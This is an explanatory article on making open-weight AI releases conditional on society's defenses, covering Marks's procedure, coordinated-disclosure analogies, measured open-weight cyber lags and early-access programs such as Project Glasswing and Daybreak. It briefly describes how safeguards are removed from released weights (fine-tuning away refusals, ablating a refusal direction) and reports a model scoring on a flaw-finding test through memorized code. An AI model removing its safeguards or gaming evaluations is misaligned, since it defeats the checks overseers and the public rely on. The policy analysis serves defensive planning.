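# Societal defense readiness as a condition for releasing capable open-weight AI models

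## What a readiness condition is and where the idea came from

A readiness condition is a rule that an AI developer publishes a model's weights only when stated defenses against the model's misuse are in place. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Publishing them makes the model open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and modify it. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers and users send it requests over the internet, so the developer can monitor their use and withdraw access. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) is an open-weight model, while OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) is a hosted one.

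A readiness condition makes the release of an AI model depend on society's defenses against its misuse, for example whether software makers have fixed the flaws that the model can find and whether DNA manufacturers check who is ordering what. Most other AI safety requirements concern the model itself, such as how its developer trained it or what it refuses to do. Proponents want a readiness condition because developers cannot take back published weights or rely on the safeguards inside them.

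Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that publishing a model cannot be undone. The weight files are small (usually under 256 gigabytes at the time) and easy to copy without trace. A developer who later discovers a problem can post a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a fraudster has good reason to keep the old one. Limited releases can leak too. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and within about a week they were on the public internet.

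Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting one line of code. When a safeguard is built into the weights, users can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples, until it stops refusing. Developers can inspect the training data when they host the model, but nobody inspects it when users fine-tune a model on a private machine. Misusing a model also takes far less money than developing one. In 2023, Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while the hardware to run it rented for about $4 an hour. They knew of no method at the time that reliably kept safeguards in place after release, though some techniques are harder to reverse than others, including "unlearning" (an attempt to strip dangerous knowledge out of the model). If the safeguards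 may fail and the release is permanent, much of the protection has to come from outside the model.

### Adaptation

The name for that outside protection, "adaptation", comes from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. The definition deliberately excludes changes to the model. The paper compares adaptation with climate policy, where governments can cut emissions or prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

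In their account, AI causes harm through a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has further consequences. Adaptation acts on the last three steps. Their running example is a criminal who uses spear phishing, fraudulent email written for a particular target, to steal a company's secrets.

- To avoid the use, companies can make the names and contact details of their staff harder to find.
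- To defend against it, they can train staff, install tools that flag suspicious messages, and let very few people open the sensitive files.
- To remedy the damage, a company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that whatever the thief sells is less useful to the buyer.

The expected harm from an AI capability can be written as *H*(*c*, *d*, *a*), where *c* is the capability, *d* is how widely it has spread, and *a* is how far society has adapted to it. Adaptation lowers *H* even if *c* and *d* stay the same. Publishing a model's weights pushes *d* close to its maximum in a day. A readiness condition requires *a* to be high enough before the weights are published.

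Bernardi and colleagues urged adaptation partly because they expected restrictions on models to weaken, but they did not propose holding models back until adaptation is complete. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020; two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to a count Bernardi and colleagues cite, 29 organizations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. So a readiness condition gives society time to adapt only while nobody else publishes an equivalent model. Helen Toner calls the available time the adaptation buffer, which starts when a leading developer first reaches a capability and ends when that capability becomes widely accessible. Adaptation can also be very slow; societies took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood.

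### From "not at first" to a procedure

Seger and colleagues had already raised the idea that a refusal to publish a model might be temporary. Their leading recommendation was that developers and governments accept that some highly capable models will be too risky to open "at least initially". They added that such models may become safe to open later, as society grows more resilient and safety mechanisms improve. They did not claim that any existing model was too risky, and the recommendation does not specify how to tell when society has become resilient enough.

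In November 2023, the AI researcher Sam Marks tried to turn this idea into a procedure. *Thoughts on open source AI* (Marks, 2023) addresses people who worry about AI safety and tend to conclude that open release of powerful models should be banned. Marks found that conclusion naive if taken literally, because the world will have changed by the time someone releases a given model, and defenders will probably have far stronger hosted systems.

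In Marks's procedure, testers first work out what significant new harms the model would make possible if everyone had it. They need at least the tools that later users will have, including the ability to fine-tune the model and combine it with the best hosted model. Their findings then go to those who can act on them, and the developer works with these parties until their systems can withstand general access to the model. For instance, if the model writes phishing email at expert level, there must be a freely available tool that detects such email very reliably. If it can guide a layperson toward a new pathogen, DNA companies that do not screen their orders have to start screening or close. Once someone has certified that society is robust, the developer may publish the model. A developer that publishes sooner counts as a bad actor, and Marks wondered about making it liable for the harm.

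Marks thought the rule gave the right result in two extreme cases. He judged that Llama 2 enabled no significant new harms, so Meta could release it at once. A model that discovered how to turn rocks and air into a black hole could never be released, since no defense exists. He also thought the procedure was hard to argue with, because once a harm has been demonstrated, the dispute is about whether anyone can block that harm rather than about openness in general.

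Much of the proposal was unfinished. The text has question marks in brackets where it should name the evaluator, the recipient of the findings and the certifier. His optimism also rested on the assumption that the best open-weight models would trail the best hosted ones by two years. He based this on his observation that Llama 2 was slightly worse than GPT-3.5, which was then 20 months old. He conceded that if open-weight models overtook hosted ones, the procedure would be reduced to a ban on any model that can cause serious new harms it cannot also reliably prevent.

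Marks only about half endorsed his own post. He had thought about the question for some 15 hours and had not shown the draft to any relevant experts, but his main doubt was about the evaluators. They might miss harms, because millions of users would have tools nearly as good as theirs. Or their assessment might be right at release but wrong a few months later, when a new hosted model arrives that is dangerous in combination with the released one. The second problem seems harder. More testers and better tools reduce the number of missed harms, but no test can cover a system that does not exist yet, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights when it appears. A commenter on the post added that old weights could become dangerous even without a new model, through better fine-tuning methods or better software around the model.

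He also suspected that the procedure might be a ban "with extra steps". It would be one if models soon became capable of catastrophe and society could not patch the weaknesses in time, even with AI help. Supporters of open release mostly expect dangerous capabilities to come more slowly, and if they are right, the procedure amounts to testing a model and then publishing it. Marks saw this as a merit, since each camp gets the policy it wants in the world it predicts. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that the range of possible new harms is so wide that nobody could show there were none, and that small teams could not afford to try.

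### The disclosure analogy

Marks modeled the idea on coordinated disclosure, a practice in computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software normally tell the maintainer privately and allow time for a repair before publishing. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the roles. A finder discovers the flaw, and a reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor that makes the product. The vendor checks the report and prepares a patch to fix the flaw. The parties then tell the public, and deployers, who run the software, install the patch. A coordinator may help if there are many vendors or if they disagree.

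Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch under its *90+30 policy*. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise, the team normally publishes them on day 90, though a vendor that is nearly done can get 14 more days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team also publishes a notice naming the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw.

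The deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, but Marks removed it. If a defense takes ten years to build, the developer waits ten years. Marks also gave the developer part of the work of defending, which security practice leaves to the party with the flaw. He recognized that the companies that ought to fix their systems could then delay forever, and he suggested that governments fine them.

His worked example was SHA-1, a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. As NIST, the US standards agency, explains, even a slight change to a message changes the string dramatically, so a recipient can tell whether anyone has tampered with it. The scheme fails if somebody can construct a collision, which is two different files with the same string. A forger could then get a signature on one contract and attach it to another. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017), in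 *Announcing the first SHA1 collision*, reported the first practical way to construct a collision, which took about nine quintillion SHA-1 computations. They showed two colliding PDF files and held back the code for making more. As Marks told it, the patch was to stop using SHA-1, and people had 90 days to do so.

He had warned that he might get details wrong, and this one matters. The 90 days were only the wait before the team released its code. Retiring SHA-1 took far longer:

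| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Cryptographers announce a serious attack on SHA-1 |
| 2006 | NIST tells federal agencies to stop using it for digital signatures as soon as practical, and to use the SHA-2 family for them after 2010 |
| 2011 | NIST deprecates it for new digital signatures |
| 2014 | Google's Chrome team announces a gradual phase-out |
| 2017 | Researchers produce the first collision |
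| 2030 | NIST's deadline for ending its remaining uses |

The 2006 instruction is in the policy statements that NIST (2022) keeps online, and the 2030 deadline is in NIST's transition plan. Phasing out SHA-1 is therefore scheduled to take 25 years, even though a replacement was available almost from the start. Stevens, who worked at the Dutch institute CWI, complained in a press release (CWI and Google, 2017) that many applications still used SHA-1 and that much of the industry had moved too slowly.

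If the team had waited for SHA-1 to disappear, its code would still be secret in 2026. On the day of the announcement, the team had only a free tool for detecting forged files and automatic protection for Gmail users in place. To be achievable, a readiness condition would have to require something like these, a working defense that protects most of the people at risk, rather than the removal of every vulnerable system.

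### Where the analogy is weak

AI developers had borrowed from security practice before Marks did. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, which it then released in stages. It used an older term for the security practice, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University soon replicated the model, and one of them objected that disclosure delays in software are often only about a month.

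Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, used the episode to ask whether the comparison holds. They argued that disclosing software flaws tends to help defenders for reasons particular to software. A vendor can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, so secrecy protects less than it seems to. The conclusion doesn't carry over to fields where these facts differ. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a method for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and there was no simple remedy short of giving up master keys.

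Many misuses of AI resemble the locks more than the software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which is useful and very old. There is no vendor to notify or to issue a fix. Detectors help only up to a point, because attackers can train their systems to evade them and screening everyone's calls would be expensive and intrusive.

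The main trouble with treating a general capability like a flaw is that a flaw usually has one owner and one fix, while a capability such as fluent persuasion or competence in virology affects thousands of organizations at once. Each organization has its own weaknesses, some of which nobody has listed. It is also difficult to warn so many organizations privately. CERT/CC advises shorter periods of secrecy when many parties are involved, because the chance of a leak "grows dramatically" with each one added.

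SHA-1 is a better comparison than an ordinary bug in this respect, though a less encouraging one, because it was used everywhere and no single company could replace it for everyone. The analogy fits best when a model's dangerous skill is finding software flaws, since each flaw it finds is in software with a maintainer who can patch it. It fits badly for biological weapons, as Marks noted in a footnote, where he allowed that the more secretive habits of biosecurity researchers might be the better guide.

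### Four forms of the condition

"Publish when society is ready" can mean at least four different rules. A developer or government may combine them, but they fail in different ways. A model that writes expert-level phishing emails to thousands of people at once can serve as an example for comparing them.

Under a **fixed delay**, the developer announces what the model can do and publishes the weights a set number of days later, as Project Zero does with software flaws. Email providers know the date, so they have a reason to hurry. The rule is simple because nobody has to judge whether the providers' filters are good enough, but the weights are released on schedule even if the filters do not work.

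Marks's procedure is a **test of evidence**. The weights stay private until someone shows that widely used filters catch the model's messages at some agreed rate. This rule addresses the danger more directly than the other three. However, it needs a certifier with the standing to declare the condition met, and it doesn't guarantee that the condition will ever be met.

In a **staged release**, the developer widens access to a model gradually and learns from each stage. Email providers and security firms might get the model first, then the public through a hosted service, and the weights would come last. The AI company Thinking Machines has set out a sequence like this, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society time to adapt. Seger and colleagues add that if the developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages, open release will probably lead to misuse,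 since users of the weights could remove those safeguards. The developer can reverse every stage except the release of the weights.

The last form is a **capability threshold that moves with resilience**, which is the natural reading of Seger and colleagues' "at least initially". A regulator or an industry body sets a level of capability below which anyone may publish, and raises it as defenses improve. In the earlier notation, the threshold is the highest *c* for which *H* stays tolerable when everyone has the model, and it rises with *a*. Small teams with modest models would have to prove little. The rule requires somebody to measure society's resilience as well as the models' capabilities. The threshold can also fall, for example if a screening program loses its funding or a new tool makes old models more dangerous. Weights that developers published under the higher threshold would then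 remain in circulation.

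## Estimating how much time defenders have

How well any of these rules works depends on the length of the adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner says the buffer begins as soon as people can clearly forecast a dangerous capability, which may be before any developer has reached it. She thought, for example, that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

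The buffer closes because any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. Training the best model in the world costs more each year, but matching last year's best model costs less, as developers find more efficient methods and chips improve. Models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models within a year, according to an August 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

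Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept falling. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects that rules meant to keep a fixed AI capability away from terrorists forever would require a similar expansion of monitoring, so she rejects the permanent restrictions that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed. But she also thinks that opponents of restriction need to do more than show that a ban would fail, because showing this doesn't reduce the danger.

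She names two ways to lengthen the buffer: limited restriction, which makes it end later, and better forecasting, which makes it start earlier. Companies already practice limited restriction when they keep their newest models hosted and openly available equivalents follow months or years later. A readiness condition is a restriction of this kind. Her example of forecasting is the uplift trial, in which a company measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Forecasting doesn't require anyone to withhold anything, but it helps with only part of the work. Before a model exists, hospitals can stockpile masks and power companies can reorganize their security teams, but nobody can use the model to search for flaws.

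Toner does not claim that the buffer will be long enough. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Even a single threat could arrive before defenses are ready if critical infrastructure proves very hard to secure. A new technique could also suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. Her argument covers misuse by people, and she is less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

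### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually estimate when the buffer will close by measuring the open-weight lag. They take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and find how much earlier a hosted model first matched it. The result depends on the tests and on what they count as a match.

For hacking skills, the most detailed measurement comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

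AISI used two kinds of test. The first was 70 narrow tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest tasks suit a technical person with little security training, and the hardest usually require ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched a hosted model five months older.

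The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated company network in which a model must carry out an entire attack by itself. One range has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a hosted model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skill or because it fails to keep track of a long task. But a real attack is also a long task, so the longer lag measured on the ranges deserves some weight.

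Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best hosted models in general capability by an average of four months. Its index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best hosted model was not significantly better. This test favors open-weight models, because Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of its data and the open-weight model had to come out ahead in only 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher than the hosted model's, the average lag rose to six months.

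Later estimates vary even more. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best hosted models had six to seven months earlier. He used a separate Epoch index of hacking skill, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. Most of these test whether a model can build an exploit, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*.

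*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a much shorter lag in general capability. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, the model matched a hosted model that was 64 days old. Amazon's Ergo, the best US open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1. By December 3, Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days, but only because 29 days had passed. The lag at release matters more for a readiness condition, because that is when everyone gets the capability. Epoch's average also includes the days between releases, which makes it longer.

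These estimates show no clear trend. AISI found that the lag on hacking had shrunk, while Epoch's average lag for general capability rose from three months in its previous reading to four. AISI also warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would catch up with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two hosted models that had made unusually large jumps in April 2026. Barry's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but he used different tests, so comparing the two doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

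### From benchmark scores to harm

Benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to the best hosted models than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers tune their models harder for public tests. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the model's benchmark results as an upper limit on its practical ability.

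Memorized code can also inflate a model's score. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that code recalled from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that recalls the original program can more easily spot the changes, an advantage it wouldn't have on a company's private software. Irregular had seen hosted models do the same, so it isn't clear how much this distorts the lag between hosted and open-weight models.

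The lag also depends heavily on the task. A Security, an Israeli company, built new web applications that no model could have seen in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run, and none of the five hosted models tested did better, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Those five came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the comparison didn't include Anthropic's models. But AISI and its US counterpart found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models at building exploits for the Chrome browser, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported.

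The testing company Vals saw a similar pattern in simulated break-ins. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that DeepSeek's model reached 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model about 81%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to cross from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek's model reached 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's reached 27. Open-weight models seem nearly as good as restricted ones at finding flaws in ordinary web applications, but further behind in long or difficult attacks.

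A capable model may not lead to harm as soon as it is available. In October 2026, the discovery of two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites, led many people to expect mass break-ins. *php2shell*, a blog post by the security company Hacktron, found no convincing public evidence of them in the following days, although many systems remained unpatched. The post suggests that stolen data is hard to turn into money and that criminals risk prison, and notes that an attacker has to adapt the exploit to each target. In Hacktron's test, two hosted models adapted the exploit within about three and a half and six hours, while three open-weight models failed. One target is too few to establish how far apart the models are, but the result suggests how an open-weight model could score well on benchmarks and still be of limited use to a criminal.

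Harm could also come sooner than the lag implies, because attackers don't need the best model if a cheap one will do. AISI estimated that one full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its testers also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, as a determined attacker might. But in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reviewed the wave of newly disclosed flaws that autumn and found little that clearly showed new harm to society. Cyberattack responders were under strain, which he took as a sign that the system was working. He thought a suspected theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was poor evidence of new harm, since thieves have been robbing that industry for years.

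### Calculating the shortfall

The lag is only half of the estimate, because defenders also need to know how long their own work will take. For software flaws, the calculation is:

*shortfall = time to find and fix + time to ship + time to install − lag − added delay*

The shortfall is the number of days when anyone can use the capability but many systems still lack the fixes. The added delay is how long the developer of an open-weight model holds back weights it could already publish.

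Suppose that defenders need 60 days to find and fix the flaws, that the fixes take another 19 days to ship (the patch gap), and that enough users install them within a further 100 days, for a total of 179 days. With a lag of 150 days, defenders are 29 days short. If the developer delays publication by two weeks, the shortfall falls to 15 days.

The 179 days are an illustration, but the lags in this table are measured ones, with months counted as 30 days:

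| Source | What it compares | Lag in days | Result | With a two-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general capability | 64 | 115 days short | 101 days short |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, narrow hacking tasks | 120 | 59 days short | 45 days short |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, narrow hacking tasks | 150 | 29 days short | 15 days short |
| Epoch AI | Average for general capability, stricter rule | 180 | 1 day to spare | 15 days to spare |
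| AISI | GLM-5.2, full simulated attack | 210 | 31 days to spare | 45 days to spare |

The defenders need a lag of at least 179 days to be ready in time, which falls within the four to seven months that AISI measured. They would be two months late or one month early, depending on which hacking test represents the danger. Epoch's two statistical rules also lead to opposite conclusions. Under the generous one, the lag is 120 days and the defenders are 59 days short. Marks's procedure assumed a lag of two years, which would have left them about 18 months to spare.

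The calculation is rough because it treats all the flaws as one batch. In practice, maintainers fix some within days, and users install those fixes while the search continues, so the shortfall applies to the last flaws in the queue. Someone also has to decide what share of users counts as "enough", because some will never install the fixes.

The formula also assumes that defenders begin work on the day from which the lag is counted. If a hospital's software supplier can't use a hosted model for security work until two months after its public release, the supplier has two months less. The formula has no term for forecasting, Toner's second lever. If organizations used an early warning to prepare their staff and systems, it would mostly shorten installation time.

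Publishing a fix can help attackers, who can study the change to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, argue that the patch gap matters more as models get better at hacking. The 19 days of shipping time may therefore be more dangerous than the 60 days before them, when the flaws were still hard to find. The same subtraction applies to biological threats, but some of those defenses take years to build, so one or two months more or less of lag would hardly change the result.

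### If restrictions buy only a few months

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think policymakers should put most of their effort into the defenses themselves. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI with nuclear weapons. Controls on nuclear weapons worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, rivals can match the best models within months, and the public can use both open-weight models and the hosted services of leading companies. They conclude that the AI available to the public is at most a few months behind the best.

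Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restrictions can give defenders only that long, the urgent task is to prepare for when that time ends. They want governments to pay for security testing in schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and to improve the screening of DNA orders. Extending the lead much further would require increasingly intrusive controls, such as licenses for models and limits on what researchers may publish. They also consider restriction brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that makes training cheaper could make it ineffective, and the damage would be worse if other defenses had been neglected.

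They concede that restricting access might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. That puts them fairly close to Toner, who also wants to use a temporary lead to build defenses.

How much a few months helps depends on how long the defensive work takes. In the example above, a delay of one month would close the whole gap. For a hospital that can't replace its equipment for several years, the same delay would make almost no difference. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is therefore more convincing for slow-moving institutions like the ones they list than for software that updates itself.

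They also admit that the US government has a poor record of funding this kind of preparation. This is a problem for both sides, because a delay achieves nothing if nobody pays for the repairs in the meantime, and a policy of putting resilience first can also stall without funding.

### When another developer can end the buffer

A developer that withholds its weights gains time only until another developer releases a model equally good at the dangerous task. On Raschka's index, no other open-weight model had caught up with Kimi K3.1 Pro 29 days after its release. If Moonshot had delayed the release by four weeks, the public would therefore have waited that much longer for the same level of general capability, assuming competitors kept to their own schedules. A delay would probably have gained less time before a model equally good at finding flaws in web applications became available. DeepSeek's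 and Z.ai's models performed similarly in A Security's test, so if either company had withheld its model, the other could still have released one about as capable.

Defenders can't rely on competitors' announcements either. In June 2026, Z.ai's chief executive told Elon Musk that the company's GLM models would reach "Mythos-class" before the first quarter of 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived" (2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). If they are right, anyone who had expected such models at the end of the year had about four months less to prepare than planned.

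They may not be entirely right. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Barry's figure of six to seven months, counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 level with hosted models from before Mythos Preview. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had already argued in June that open-weight models had closed the gap. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model that month, was still significantly less capable than the strongest US hosted models. Restricting Mythos Preview was probably still giving defenders more time in June.

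To meet a readiness condition, defenders therefore have to start preparing when a capability appears in a hosted model, or when someone can forecast it. If they wait until a developer proposes to publish weights, most of the lag will have passed. They also need to plan for the shortest plausible lag rather than the average. With 64 days, the defenders in the example could find and fix the flaws but not ship the fixes, so they would have to begin with the flaws that endanger the most people.

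Defenders would have more time if several leading open-weight developers accepted the same release condition than if only one did, because the delay would last until a developer outside the group caught up. Once anyone has published an equivalent model, waiting no longer keeps that capability from attackers, and the condition needs an immediate review.

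## Giving defenders access before the public

With early access, a developer lets chosen defenders use a model before the public can. A browser maker that starts 60 days early cuts its own shortfall by 60 days, as if the developer had held the weights back for 60 more days. A hospital supplier without early access gains nothing directly, so the benefit depends largely on which defenders the developer admits.

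### Stages on the way to open weights

The fullest plan for an open-weight model is Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company, which runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker, would widen access in stages:

1. Defenders get inference access, which means they can send the model requests and read its answers. They use it to find weaknesses and patch their systems.
2. Vetted defenders may also fine-tune the model to build defensive tools. The winning team in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.
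3. Vetted safety researchers get white-box access, so they can study the weights and the calculations inside the model.
4. The public gets monitored access, which shows the developer how people try to misuse the model while it can still stop them.
5. The developer may publish the weights.

In the second stage, the weights stay on the company's machines while users supply their own data and training methods. Thinking Machines concedes that a malicious user could get more capability from the model by training it than by sending it requests. But it considers this less risky than open release because it can still monitor users and cut off their access.

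The third stage looks the riskiest. Researchers with access to weights have learned how safeguards fail, finding for example that removing a single direction in a model's internal activity can stop it from refusing requests. Thinking Machines does not say whether researchers in this stage would receive copies of the weights. If they did, one leak could end the staged release, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Letting them work on the developer's machines would be safer.

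Thinking Machines has not yet had to rely on this plan. Before it published its Inkling models, four outside organizations tested them, and its own staff trained versions to comply with harmful requests. The company concluded that the models were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. That finding justified release without any judgment about society's defenses, but the company couldn't reach the same finding about a model more dangerous than anything already public. For such a model, it has yet to decide what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or how to measure readiness. It says the stages must move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date.

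### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched the best-known early-access scheme on April 7, 2026, for its hosted model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners. They are three large cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four hardware makers (Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

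Members could search their own code and open-source code for flaws and run penetration tests, which are authorized attacks on a system to test its security. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations and asked partners to share what they learned where possible.

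Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days but set no end date for early access, and it expected the work to continue for many months. After 45 days, it explained in an interim report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), that it was keeping Mythos-class models from the public because nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. General release therefore depended on stronger safeguards and did not have to wait for partners to repair their software. In that respect Glasswing was not a readiness condition, though it served part of the same purpose by giving defenders early access.

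The scheme grew quickly. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. The new members had to meet security requirements before joining. About a week later, the company released a safeguarded version, Claude Fable 5, to the public, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). The original members therefore had a head start of about nine weeks from the launch, and many had used the model for several weeks before that. They kept an advantage after the public release because Fable 5 blocks dual-use cyber work, meaning tasks that could help attackers as well as defenders.

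In August, Anthropic found a way to reach more defenders without letting them instruct the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning product that runs the successor model on a customer's code. The customer receives a list of flaws with suggested patches but cannot ask the model to write an exploit. Since October, Anthropic has also offered direct access through three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program, and it is moving Glasswing members to the highest tier.

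### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 for both individuals and companies, with automated identity checks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* later reported that OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. People who gave more proof that they were defenders could request more access, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI also let CAISI and AISI evaluate GPT-5.4-Cyber and its safeguards.

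By May the scheme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request for a working exploit of a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A defender might need such an exploit to test a fix. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a program that looks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a test server to try it on, but declines to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI previewed to defenders of critical infrastructure, also writes a program for attacking a live website.

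Trusted Access for Cyber later became the access system within a larger program called Daybreak, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI tested how often its models would answer requests about advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login. Its general model answered 2.0% of them for Blue members and 1.5% for the public, while the specialized model for Red members answered 95.0%. Nearly all the extra help with these techniques therefore goes to Red members, so careful vetting matters most for that tier.

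The table compares Daybreak's tiers with those in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A red team attacks its own organization's or a client's systems to test them.

| Tier | Who may apply | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations on paid plans | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits |
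| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users each | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analyzing malware, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organizations | Advanced flaw research, confirming exploits, security testing |

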